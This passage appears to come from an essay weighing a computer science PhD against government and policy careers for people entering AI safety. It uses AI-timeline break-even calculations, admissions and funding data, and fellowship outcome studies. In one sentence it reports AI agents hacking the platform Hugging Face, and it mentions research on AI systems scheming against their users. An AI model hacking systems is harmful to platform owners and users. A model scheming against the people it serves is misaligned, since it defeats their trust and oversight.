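The usual long training for technical safety research is a PhD in computer science, in which the student spends several years on original research under a professor, publishes papers and earns a credential. In the United States, the university normally covers the costs. Of the people who earned computer science PhDs there in 2024, 87% had received tuition remission, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the federal science statistics agency. Stipends are about $40,000 a year, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). The degree is also a way for foreigners to enter the country, and 58% of the 2024 graduates held temporary visas.

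Advice on whether to do a PhD conflicts. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that newcomers undervalue the degree and that it trains people to lead research better than the alternatives do. The essay mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded the research non-profit FAR.AI. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), Bilal Chughtai recommends that even people who are unsure apply, because applying is a small commitment and a student can leave. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote in March 2023 that personal fit should count for more than AI timelines. Jan Wehner, who quit a PhD in Germany, argues against doing one in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. He thinks that people in the field care little about credentials and that a PhD commits people for a long time when advanced AI might come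 soon.

Gleave, Wehner and Chughtai are each partly generalising from their own experience. Gleave finished his PhD and enjoyed it, Wehner was unhappy when he left his, and Chughtai had applied for one the year before he wrote.

### Which jobs use the degree

A PhD is most useful to research leads, the people who generate research ideas, choose among them and decide how to respond to the results. Gleave thinks AI safety has too few of them. Research engineers mostly carry out other people's ideas, and Gleave would send future engineers straight to a good team, where people learn to build and run experiments faster than in a PhD. An older 80,000 Hours guide, *AI safety technical research career review*, similarly tells strong software engineers that they could apply for engineering roles at once, even without a machine learning background, and says that people who could get into one of the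 ten best machine learning PhD programmes would be on track to become research leads.

So the undergraduate has a real choice to make, while the mid-career engineer hardly does unless he wants to lead research.

Anyone who wants to be a professor needs a PhD. Chughtai would like more people to consider that path, because a professor at a prestigious university can set up a safety lab. He adds that government agencies, and large organisations that cannot judge technical ability, rely on degrees much more than small start-ups do. Wehner accepts that a PhD adds credibility in AI governance. His claim that credentials matter little is about AI companies and safety organisations, so he and Chughtai disagree less than their headlines suggest.

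Even among technical employers, the advice has changed. In a 2018 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, recommended a machine learning PhD because the team most lacked people with one or with equivalent experience. Wehner says that employers now want to see good work, whatever the degree. His examples are the heads of interpretability (research into what happens inside AI models) at Google and Anthropic, neither of whom has a graduate degree. Gleave, however, noticed that most research leads at industry labs seem to have PhDs. Both could easily be right, because most leads could have PhDs even if a few prominent ones don't. Nobody appears to have published a count of the degrees held by recent fellowship alumni and by the people safety teams hired in 2025 and 2026.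 Settling the question would require that count, along with what the job advertisements asked for.

### How long it takes, and where graduates go

The median computer science PhD graduate of 2024 took 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, or 6.8 years from the start of graduate school, and was 30 at graduation, according to NCSES. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) notes that more than 90% of new doctorate holders answer the survey, so the figures are solid for the people they cover. If the undergraduate started in autumn 2027 and took 5.7 years, they would finish in the middle of 2033. Taking 5.7 years instead of five raises the break-even multiplier from 2.1 to 2.4 with the base credences from the previous section, and from 3.3 to 4.1 with the early-leaning ones.

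European PhDs can be shorter. Marius Hobbhahn did his at Tübingen in Germany from 2020 to 2023, then founded Apollo Research, which studies the risk that AI systems scheme against the people using them. But he spent the two years before his PhD on a master's degree, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. A student with only a bachelor's degree who follows the same route will also train for about five years.

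NCSES surveys only people who finished, so its figures can't be used to estimate a new student's chance of finishing. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the main survey of North American computing departments, reports yearly totals of students and degrees. Those totals don't give a completion rate either, because students who graduate in the same year may have started in different years. Anyone who plans on 5.7 years is assuming that they will finish.

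The Computing Research Association's 2025 survey found that 62% of new US computing PhDs whose employment was known had gone to industry, 32% to academia and 3% to government. These shares are based on 1,515 graduates. Departments did not know what had happened to another 578. Among departments that report every year, industry's share fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024 and then recovered to 61%. These figures cover all of computing. AI and machine learning are the most common specialties among new graduates, but the survey does not give their industry share separately or count safety jobs. It is evidence that computing PhDs find work, but not that they find it in AI safety.

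### Whether a PhD makes better researchers

Gleave's argument for a PhD is that it gives students frequent feedback from experienced researchers. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor often sees at once whether it is promising, so a student who proposes an idea every week learns something every week instead of twice a year. The student can also learn how other professors, postdocs and senior students judge ideas, and eventually come to disagree with them for good reasons. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, which independent researchers, who usually work alone, have trouble finding. Employees get help, but often on a research agenda that somebody else has chosen, and at safety non-profits their colleagues may be too junior to mentor well.

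Wehner thinks the same arrangement gives students slow feedback. Projects run for months or years, the supervisor may not be an expert on the topic, and the student finds out only long afterwards whether anyone will publish or use the work. In a company, managers check in more often and researchers hear which safety problems are urgent. He thinks academics often spend years on problems that don't matter much because they lack that information.

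Wehner and Gleave agree on more than this suggests. Wehner says that a great mentor outweighs these differences between institutions, and that people develop "research taste" by having the freedom to have ideas and watch them fail. Gleave says that it matters enormously where a person studies, and thinks an engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the average supervisor, and someone with an offer can find out about their particular one. Gleave suggests asking how good the professor is as a researcher and as a mentor, how interested they are in AI safety, and how much freedom students have to choose projects. Current students can answer most of these questions. Wehner also warns about professors who need someone for a project that a grant already pays for, because the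 student then loses the freedom that makes a PhD attractive.

Both also warn that a PhD can harm mental health. Students work on hard problems, often alone, and may go months without encouragement, only for a conference to reject their paper for poor reasons. Gleave suspects that independent researchers and staff at some non-profits fare no better. For someone prone to depression, the damage can last beyond the degree and could push the multiplier below 1.

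A reader of Gleave's essay objected that many PhDs teach bad methods and reward writing that obscures more than it explains. The reply was that a PhD teaches good habits, such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating experiments with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals, and that work by people without a PhD or close mentoring often lacks these. According to the reply, most students with poor supervisors also turned out to be fine researchers, though the admissions process might explain much of that.

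The same concession weakens Gleave's claim that PhDs have a better track record than the alternatives. Good programmes admit people who can already show some skill at research, and many of them would have done well elsewhere. No study isolates the effect of a PhD on what a safety researcher later achieves, so every training multiplier for a PhD is a guess. A useful study would compare applicants who barely got in with applicants who narrowly missed out, looking at their work ten years later.

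### Is a threefold gain worth five years?

Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years. He thinks this path looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better if there are ten years, because that leaves five for the work. A commenter objected that people confuse AI arriving within ten years with AI arriving in ten years. An even chance of AI within ten years includes the possibility that it arrives next year, so the commenter argued that people should start research as soon as possible. Another person replied that research need not be useful in every possible case. They argued that researchers differ so much in what they achieve that a PhD could plausibly make someone's research three times as good, which would justify having half as much time to do it.

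The commenter's distinction is correct, but it favours the PhD. Suppose a student produces nothing useful during a five-year PhD. If AI arrives in exactly ten years, the PhD has to double her later output to break even. If instead the chance of arrival is the same every year, with an even chance that AI arrives within h years, the PhD has to multiply her later output by 2^(5/h). For h = 10 that is only about 1.4, because AI might not arrive for 20 or 30 years. On these assumptions, a threefold gain justifies the delay whenever h is more than about 3.2 years.

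Falling leverage raises the required h considerably. If the value of a year's work drops by 10% annually, h has to be at least 6.1 years for a threefold gain to justify the PhD. If it drops by 20%, a threefold gain is not quite enough, even if AI never arrives.

The figure of three is the weaker part of the reply. Some researchers are far more productive than others, but that does not show that a PhD moves anyone from the less productive group to the more productive one. A student who would have been excellent anyway gains much less than the comparison implies.

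Lawsen made a similar calculation in 2023 from a Metaculus forecast that gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive more than six years later. He divided 41 by the remaining 91 and found that a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value, so the career would have to become slightly more than twice as valuable to make up for the delay. This calculation values a career that starts a month before AGI the same as one that starts twenty years before, a simplification that suits a book better than a degree. Lawsen did not put much weight on the result because he doubted that anyone could forecast AGI reliably and thought the differences between people and between PhDs mattered more.

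One reader answered that shorter timelines should still mean fewer PhDs, because a student then needs better personal fit to justify one. That seems right, at least for people whose multiplier is close to the break-even point. Lawsen accepted that timelines matter in some ways. If AI comes early, it will probably have come from scaling up current methods, and academics have trouble working on the most advanced models, so a student's research would be least useful in the case where she has no time to do anything after it. He also thought it was a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether one could go straight into the job.

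### Applying first and deciding later

Chughtai wrote for people who had just finished a research programme such as MATS and had no firm plans. His argument applies even if they don't want a PhD. Many American programmes have deadlines around 15 December for a start the following September, so applicants have most of a year to decide whether to go, and skipping a round means waiting another year. To start in autumn 2027, the undergraduate would have to apply by about December 2026. Her view of AI timelines may well change before the course begins, given how far some forecasts moved between August and November 2026.

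Chughtai estimates that applying takes a few days of full-time work, or up to a few weeks for someone applying carefully to many places, and costs about $80 per application. Suppose an applicant spends two weeks on it and thinks she has a one-in-five chance of getting an offer and then wanting to accept it. Applying is worthwhile if, in those cases, the PhD beats her next best option by more than ten weeks of work, which is a small gain over a whole career. The letters of recommendation are often the hard part, because she needs about three established researchers who know her work. Without them, her chance of a good offer may be far below one in five.

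The value of being free to leave is harder to judge. Wehner counts three to seven years of lock-in against the PhD, but his own experience supports Chughtai. Before starting, Wehner committed to a review and to leaving if the PhD was no longer right for him. When the time came, he was unhappy and unproductive, and he left. He now says many more students should quit. He also gained something from those years, publishing on the safety and interpretability of language models at major conferences, according to *Jan Wehner*, his staff profile at IAPS, the policy think tank where he now works.

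Leaving a PhD that is going badly helps more the sooner it happens. In the earlier example, a five-year PhD was equally likely to triple the undergraduate's yearly output or to raise it by only 20%, and finishing it averaged 7.8 units, the same as going straight to work. If she can tell after one year that she is in the 20% case, and leaves, her average rises to almost 9. If she takes three years to leave, it is 8.1. With the early-leaning credences, she averages only 3.9 even if she can leave after one year, against 4.6 for starting work at once. The option to leave therefore makes a PhD less risky, but does not make it worthwhile if it starts too late.

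One year may also be too little to judge by, because American students often spend part of their first year or two on classes and may have done little research by their first review. Leaving can also be painful. Wehner says that people feel they are failing or letting others down, and Chughtai warns that leaving may upset the supervisor and make it harder for the next safety-minded applicant. Foreign students whose right to stay depends on the course have even more reason not to quit. The visa is also a reason for them to start a PhD, since one commenter on Chughtai's post calls study one of the easiest routes to long-term permission to work in the United States.

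### Safety research during the degree

Most of the calculations so far assume that the student achieves nothing until she graduates. Lawsen thinks this is badly wrong, and that a PhD is closer to an entry-level research job than to more years of school. One of his examples is Collin Burns, who wrote a well-known alignment paper in the second year of his PhD. In the break-even formula, r measures useful work like this done during the degree.

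How much r helps depends on when in the degree the useful work happens. Gleave recommends that students spend the first year or two learning to carry out projects, if necessary other people's projects unrelated to safety. During this time they keep a list of ideas and ask safety researchers about the best ones, before moving on to their own ideas. This is sensible training, but it puts the useful work in the years that AI is most likely to cut off. The table gives the multiplier needed for a five-year PhD to match starting work now.

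| Useful work during the PhD | Credences 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Credences 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| None for two years, then 0.6 of the normal rate | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 of the normal rate from the start | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Someone who starts a PhD with research experience and a supervisor interested in safety can be near the bottom row. Gleave and Wehner both suggest working for a while first, and Gleave notes that doing so may let someone skip the apprenticeship stage. At r = 1 the delay has no downside, so any improvement makes the PhD worthwhile.

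Wehner would expect a low r for most students. In his view, most papers have no effect on the world, and academics tend to ask whether an idea will make a popular paper before asking whether it will make AI safer. Gleave agrees that a PhD does little to teach students to judge whether an idea will make AI safer, and recommends learning this through safety conferences, internships or a desk at an AI safety hub. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* advises students to keep to one or two active projects and avoid crowded topics.

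The choice also depends on what the student would otherwise do. Safety jobs are hard to get, and Wehner counts the lack of a better option as a good reason for a PhD. If the undergraduate's alternative is a software job that does nothing for AI safety, she would contribute more during the degree by writing even a few modest papers. Wehner adds that her PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation that turned her down would hire another safety researcher.

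### Admissions, funding and access to models since 2025

American universities have been cutting PhD places. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students across all subjects for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, when admissions had already fallen substantially. Domestic applications rose by 3%, so Americans were competing harder for fewer places. International applications fell by 21%.

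In computing, the fall began in 2025, when new computer science PhD enrolments dropped by 15% at the departments that report every year, according to the Computing Research Association. Between 2022 and 2025, applications to those departments had risen by 44% from Americans and by 88% from abroad. Across all respondents to the 2025 survey, roughly one application in eight led to an offer. Most people apply to several programmes, so an applicant's chance of getting at least one offer is higher than one in eight.

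Miller and Smith blame immigration policy and cancelled or delayed federal research grants. Both work for the universities' association, which lobbies for research funding, and they do not test how much each cause contributed. Still, the link to grants is plausible, because universities pay many doctoral students out of grants and now hesitate to promise five or six years of support. Some admit students only to departments that can show they have the money, and some have paused doctoral admissions altogether.

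Students can also lose funding after admission. When agencies cancelled grants midway, some students had to give up their thesis topic and find a new supervisor, and some lost more than a year. One extra year raises the break-even multiplier for a five-year PhD from 2.1 to 2.6, or from 3.3 to 4.6 with the early-leaning credences. In 2024, Chughtai advised never doing a PhD without funding. Applicants now also have reason to ask what happens if the supervisor's grant ends. Europe is an alternative, and more students seem to be choosing it. New international graduate enrolment fell by 19% in the United States last year and rose by 5% in Europe and 3% in the UK, according to The Business Standard's *Hard times for PhD degrees in US*.

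Academics also have far less computing power than AI companies, and they cannot look inside the most advanced commercial models or use unreleased ones. Wehner calls this a medium-sized problem. A student can show that an idea works on a small model, with perhaps 7 billion parameters, but someone with a larger budget then has to take it up. He and others he knows regularly dropped ideas because they lacked the computing power. These limits matter less for some kinds of work, including interpretability, theory, building benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Many academic budgets can cover running an advanced model or fine-tuning it slightly.

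The problem is worst for anyone who wants to study how AI is changing AI research. METR's researchers measured this from inside Anthropic, but a PhD student would be studying it from outside.

### When AI does the junior work

New PhD students and junior engineers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. AI agents now do part of this work, and their share appears to be growing fast, judging by OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks. Whether that makes research training more or less valuable depends on which skills it improves.

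Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on engineering and 20 on choosing the question and interpreting the results. Training that doubles a person's engineering speed cuts the project to 60 days, a multiplier of 1.7. Training that doubles their speed at choosing questions and interpreting results cuts it only to 90, a multiplier of 1.1. If AI then makes the engineering ten times faster, an untrained person finishes in 28 days. The engineering training now saves 4 days, so its multiplier falls to 1.2, while the other training saves 10 and its multiplier rises to 1.6.

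Gleave thinks a PhD is best at teaching people to generate and judge ideas, and he would send those who want engineering skill to a company. His argument gets stronger if AI takes over engineering well before judgement. Wehner expects AI to make most areas of capabilities research (the work of making AI more powerful) ten times faster before it does the same for safety research, partly because capabilities research relies more on engineering and less on new insight. If he is right, human judgement will remain scarce in safety for somewhat longer, which supports Gleave's argument. But AI would also become more powerful sooner, leaving less time to finish a degree.

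Other effects of AI tools count against the PhD. Gleave's main objection to independent research was slow feedback, but an independent researcher whose agents can test an idea in a week no longer waits six months. AI systems may also become good at judging which ideas are promising, which would reduce the advantage of having a mentor. Employers, however, can ignore degrees only as long as a portfolio shows what an applicant can do, and it shows less when agents did much of the work. A degree, or a letter from a supervisor who watched the student think, could then count for more. All of this is conjecture, because nobody has yet followed students who trained with these tools into their careers.

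For a student already in a programme, the most immediate effect of agents may be on r. If agents shorten the apprenticeship at the start from two years to one, and she then works on safety at 0.6 of the normal rate, the break-even multiplier under the early-leaning credences drops from 2.8 to 2.3. The risk is that she learns less from the shorter apprenticeship. Gleave thinks people learn to judge ideas through hands-on work on many projects, so a student who hands every experiment to an agent may learn less from each one, even if she finishes more of them.

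## Government and policy careers

A government career is harder to plan than a PhD, which has a roughly known end date. Influence in government grows with each promotion, but it also depends on vacancies, elections and crises. The junior civil servant from the first section expects to reach a senior post around 2036 if she stays. At a think tank she would have no official authority, but she could put her own proposals in front of lawmakers next year. Her choice depends on how quickly she could be promoted, and on whether influence over governments' big decisions about AI comes from rank.

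### Which steps can go faster

The US federal government places most of its office staff on a ladder of 15 grades called the General Schedule. From grade 5 upwards, employees must spend 52 weeks in one grade before they become eligible for the next, according to the Office of Personnel Management (2026), the government's HR agency, which proposed in May to abolish the wait. Under this rule, someone six promotions away from a senior post needs at least six years to reach it, however good her work is.

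The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations both tried and failed to end this rule, according to Government Executive (2026). OPM argues that the wait dates from a time when nothing else stopped people from being promoted too fast, and that government-wide qualification standards now do so. Its director, Scott Kupor, also wants performance to replace education requirements for promotion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief Wants to End Time, Education-Based Promotions* (2026).

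Ending the rule would only remove a minimum wait. The civil servant would still need a vacancy above her and the experience to win it. Tarquinii (2026), in *OPM is ending a promotion rule*, argues that managers should pay closer attention to who gets the assignments that make people competitive for promotion. Her choice of projects therefore matters a good deal if she wants to advance quickly. She can also gain experience outside the service, because the wait applies to promotions within it and outsiders can enter at a higher grade.

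Security clearances are harder to speed up. In the United States an employer has to sponsor the application, so a newcomer cannot get a clearance before applying for jobs. She can have her records in order, but she cannot control how long the background investigation takes.

A president can use a political appointment to put an outsider straight into a senior post, although many such posts need the Senate's approval. Alumni of TechCongress, a fellowship that places technologists in congressional offices, have reached posts this senior. One of its first fellows became a deputy assistant secretary at the Commerce Department and another became policy director of the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*. The second fellow got there within about seven years of the first placements in 2015, because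 the Defense Department merged that centre into another office in 2022. Nobody can plan on an appointment, however, because it depends on who wins the presidency and whom they trust.

Candidates have to wait for scheduled elections. The next regular election to the House of Representatives is in November 2028, and the winners take their seats in January 2029. Virginia and New Jersey elect state legislators in November 2027, so a first-time candidate could hold state office a year earlier. Forethought argues that supporting candidates for state or junior national office is worth more if AI research is automated in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027, because those offices can lead to more powerful ones. The same reasoning applies to running for those offices.

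### How soon each route gives influence

The table shows when someone who decides in November 2026 could start on each route, assuming that fellowships keep this year's calendar.

| Route | Likely start | Basis for the date | First influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | Early 2027 | Todd says people can enter policy roles in a couple of months | Published proposals, briefings for officials |
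| Legislative staff | Early 2027 | New members of Congress take office in January | Questions for hearings, text for bills |
| Federal civil service | About March 2027 | Hiring takes 98 days on average | Advice and drafts for superiors |
| US government AI testing body | About March 2027 | The same average, if it applies | Test results that officials use |
| TechCongress fellowship | January 2028 | Selection in summer, placement in January | The same as legislative staff |
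| Horizon fellowship | Summer 2028 | Deadline in August, placement the next summer | Depends on the host office |
| Seat in the US House | January 2029 | Election in November 2028 | Votes, bills, committee work |
| Senior civil service post | About 2036 | Ten years at the usual speed of promotion | Decisions, and control over staff and budgets |

The 98-day average, which *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) cites from a 2020 report, is more than twice the time a private employer typically takes. It does not measure how long an applicant waits for a suitable vacancy. Todd's estimate, from his interview with 80,000 Hours, covers several kinds of AI-related work and is only his impression.

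Someone who has just missed a fellowship deadline may get into government faster by applying for jobs directly. Horizon places experts on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in agencies, Congress and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the 2027 timetable. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows then train part-time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start in the summer. The whole process takes nine to twelve months. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship gets people into the executive branch sooner, but it is for professionals with government or policy experience.

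Eligibility rules also slow down new graduates. Horizon's junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD, can only go to think tanks. Ordinary fellows, who typically have at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD, can also go to agencies or Congress. A PhD usually takes much longer than three years, so relevant work is the quicker way to qualify.

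The mid-career engineer may lose less salary than he expects. Horizon pays fellows $130,000 a year. Senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years of experience, receive $190,000 or more. He could also prepare through Horizon's Career Accelerator, which runs online from September to May. According to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), it offers policy training, coaching on applications and access to jobs that employers do not advertise.

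AI security institutes are government bodies that test AI models. They suit engineers particularly well, because even a junior engineer's test results could influence officials. The UK's AI Security Institute sits inside a government department. Its American counterpart, CAISI, may gain more power soon. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects it to become the home of American AI regulation and wants Congress to fund it properly.

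### What fellows do afterwards

More than 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to a notice Binghamton University published. That figure includes people at think tanks, so the share in government may be lower. The programme is also young, and Horizon's notice for the previous round gave the same percentage for "dozens" of alumni.

TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) uses a narrower measure, counting only the 35 of its 130 fellows (27%) who became full-time congressional staff. It leaves out fellows who moved to a federal agency, so comparing the two programmes' figures cannot show which does better. Five of the 35 came from the 2025 group, which had 14 members according to TechCongress' call for 2026 applications. These five had permanent jobs by December 2025, within about a year of starting. One went to Republican Senator Cynthia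 Lummis' office to work on AI and export controls, and another went to Democratic Representative Jan Schakowsky's office to work on issues including emerging technologies.

The TechCongress fellowship is small, so it is risky to build a plan around. According to its review of 11 years of recruitment, TechCongress wanted 20 fellows for 2026 and placed 15 in January 2026.

Older technology fellowships were worse at keeping people in government. Sarah Schacht followed 438 fellows from three programmes between 2011 and 2019. Only 76 of them, or 17%, were still working in government two jobs after the fellowship, according to FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Schacht relied partly on LinkedIn and public résumés, and a surprising number of fellows could not be found online. She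 also found that fellows who want to stay often start looking for a job too late, and that they should start six to eight months before the fellowship ends. Horizon's junior fellowship lasts six months, so a junior fellow would need to start looking by the first day.

None of these percentages measures what a fellowship adds, because the people who win one already want to work in policy. Linos and her co-authors addressed this by comparing changes in employment between fellows and finalists who narrowly missed out, which removes any lasting difference between the two groups. They followed the careers of 2,141 people from four American programmes for up to nine years after they applied. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank but remained eight years after the fellowship began.

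The study's comparison of fellows with rejected finalists is much better evidence than a programme's own success rate. However, selectors may have favoured people who were about to enter government anyway, and none of the four programmes specialises in AI. The study also counts any federal, state or local job as a success, however little influence it carries. Of the rejected finalists, 57% worked in government at some point afterwards, so someone turned down at that stage still has a good chance of getting in. A fellowship mostly gets people in sooner, which matters more to someone who expects AI to arrive early.

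### Hiring and job security since 2025

The Trump administration ended one of the four programmes, the Presidential Management Fellows programme, in early 2025, while its latest applicants were waiting for results. Fortune (2025) reported on one semifinalist, Jenn Kauffman, who had watched the layoffs begin and worried about whether the programme would survive.

The federal workforce shrank by 10.3% that year. According to Pew figures in *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent*, about 348,000 people left and about 117,000 joined, less than half as many as had joined the year before. Only 7% of federal staff are under 30, compared with 22% of workers elsewhere.

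Since then the administration has tried to win young people back. In March 2026 it opened the Early Career Talent Network, a recruitment site for jobs in fields such as engineering, finance and project management. Its Tech Force hires engineers for two years in teams that report directly to agency leaders, which could give newcomers access that normally takes much longer to earn. In August, OPM set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires should be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). If outside hiring stays near its 2025 level, the goal would mean almost 39,000 early-career hires a year, but agencies could meet a percentage target without hiring more people overall.

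The recruitment drive has had problems. A virtual hiring fair in October was open only to people already in the federal hiring process, so it could not help someone who had just decided to apply. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM touts ‘hire-palooza’ event for early-career employees*, reported that a good-government group also criticised OPM for giving out too little information about it. In November, Kupor and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, went to Texas Christian University to urge students to consider federal careers. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*, reported that young workers are losing interest in such careers, which may mean less competition for those who still want to apply.

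Senior policy jobs have become less secure, which matters more for a long career. Under a new employment category, Schedule Policy/Career, federal agencies can dismiss people in policy-making posts without the usual protections. The White House estimated that about 50,000 of 2.1 million federal employees would move into it, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*. The rule was due to take effect in March 2026, though the president must still decide which posts it covers. Unions and an environmental employees' group are challenging it in court, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons*. Four further rules move several kinds of appeal against dismissal and similar actions from a separate board to the Office of Personnel Management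 (OPM) itself (Wagner 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*).

Those 50,000 posts include many that an ambitious civil servant would hope to reach. If reaching one took ten years and the new rules added a 5% chance of dismissal each year, she would have only a 60% chance of still being there at the end. Turnover also creates vacancies, so the people who stay may be promoted faster, unless agencies abolish the empty posts.

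Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, according to Wiblin. New members of Congress choose their own staff, and the party that takes control of a committee can appoint more of the committee's staff, so anyone who wants a legislative job should apply within weeks.

Those staff should have plenty to do even if President Trump vetoes strict AI laws. On Wiblin's figures, Democrats are 4 votes short of overcoming a filibuster in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 more votes there and up to 40 more in the House. Congress can still pass measures that both parties support, such as better security for AI models, and attach others to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign. It can also question nominees and make company staff testify under oath. A junior aide with technical knowledge can write those questions and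 recognize evasive answers in the first year.

In the UK, civil servants usually win promotion by applying for an advertised vacancy, and no general rule requires them to spend a year in each grade. The EU is slower than the United States because its Staff Regulations require officials to spend at least two years in a grade before promotion. An official who enters at AD5, the usual graduate grade, needs four promotions and at least eight years to reach AD9, the lowest grade at which anyone heads a unit. Temporary contracts are a faster way in, and the EU's AI Office has used them to hire technical specialists, but they do not automatically lead to a permanent post.

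### Rank and openings

Todd guesses that ten years of advancing in government makes someone 10 or even 100 times as able to help, which implies growth of 26% or 58% a year. Most of their influence would therefore come late in the decade. After three years, they would have exercised only 11% of the decade's total influence if their ability rises tenfold, and 3% if it rises a hundredfold. If AI arrived in late 2029, nearly all the benefit of advancing would be lost.

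Some people in AI policy think that most of what a person achieves in a career will now come from a few unpredictable openings. Their example is March 2020, when governments had to respond to Covid within weeks. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly. They advise newcomers to choose a narrow subject on which nobody has more than a couple of years' head start and read almost everything written about it, which may take only a few months. They say they have seen newcomers become leading experts in such a subject within 12 months.

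Wiblin makes a similar case about the next shocking AI incident. He thinks the willingness to regulate AI could suddenly increase 10- or 100-fold, and that the following days and weeks may be the most important in AI policy. He therefore argues that people should draft good legislation now, while there is time to think. He also warns that the debate will change, because most of the legislators involved will know less about AI than today's specialists, and politicians will need a simple message for an angry public. A detailed technical proposal that nobody can explain in a sentence may then be useless.

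Unpredictable openings do not by themselves favour the quick route. Suppose the civil servant starts with 1 unit of influence a year, rises steadily to 10 by the end of year ten and stays there. At a think tank, she would have 1 unit in the first year and 3 a year after that. With the base credences from the earlier sections, she averages 36 units in the civil service and 21 at the think tank. With the early-leaning credences, the averages are 15 and 12. If openings are equally likely in every year, these averages are the same whether her influence comes steadily or all at once in a few crises.

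The think tank comes out ahead, 10 to 6.6, if all the openings fall within the next four years, before AI arrives. It also comes out narrowly ahead under the base credences if leverage falls by 20% a year. The example favors the civil service because it assumes steady growth, but much of a civil servant's authority comes only with a senior post.

The other question is how much rank matters during an opening. In a crisis, a minister may read a good draft from anyone, but a senior official often decides which drafts the minister sees. The think tank's advantage grows if rank matters little, but if it matters as much as usual, the junior specialist needs a senior contact to pass the draft on.

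Neither side has much evidence. Todd says that people who started working on AI around 2015 or 2016 now often hold senior positions in non-profits, safety teams and governments. That fits the view that seniority compounds, but he does not say how many others started then and did not reach such positions. His range of 10 to 100 is also too wide to decide many cases. The fellowship study shows that people who enter government tend to stay, which they would need to do to reach senior posts, but it does not show how much influence they gain.

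Some good examples support the case for openings. TechCongress says that its fellows managed the investigation into the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's allegations and helped organise the Senate hearing with OpenAI's Sam Altman. Nobody could have planned a career around Haugen's disclosures, and the fellows were temporary staff. However, the programme chose to advertise these successes, and its fellows brought technical experience from earlier jobs. Wiblin thinks two sudden events did most to build support for AI action in Congress this year: AI agents' hacks of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. His view supports the claim that openings matter, but it doesn't show that newcomers are the ones who use them.

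The Covid example fits both views, since it includes both people who had prepared for years and people who had not. The 12-month claim is based on personal acquaintances, without a count of the people who tried and failed. A fair test would identify whose work shaped a set of important AI policy decisions, then record how senior those people were and how long they had worked on the subject.

### From philosophy to AI policy

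Jess Whittlestone's career, which Todd describes in his book and in the 80,000 Hours interview, has elements of both models. As a philosophy student at Oxford, she was most interested in the philosophy of mind and wanted to continue, but she could not see how to have much impact that way. She explored other paths, including policy and non-profits, then worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. She then moved into AI ethics and policy and eventually became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank that works on extreme risks. *TIME* named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI.

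She got there by moving between institutions rather than rising through one, so a rule about years in grade would hardly have affected her. Her career capital was skill in using evidence to make policy, which she could apply to more than one subject and take from job to job. She also moved into AI policy before governments began to pay attention and it became a leading political issue.

Many more people now work on AI policy, so a newcomer in 2026 could not copy her timing, though they could still be as willing to change fields. Todd's account leaves out the dates, so readers cannot tell whether her route was quicker than spending ten years in the civil service. He tells her story because it turned out well. Judging the odds would require knowing what happened to other philosophy students who left for policy jobs at about the same time.

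## Moving into AI safety work within months

An adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken with hundreds of people about working on AI risk thinks that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can switch to the field within three months. How long a switch really takes matters more if AI may arrive early. The early-leaning credences leave an average of 4.6 working years, of which three months is 5% and a year is 22%.

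The adviser recommends six steps. Most of them give employers evidence that an outsider's CV lacks.

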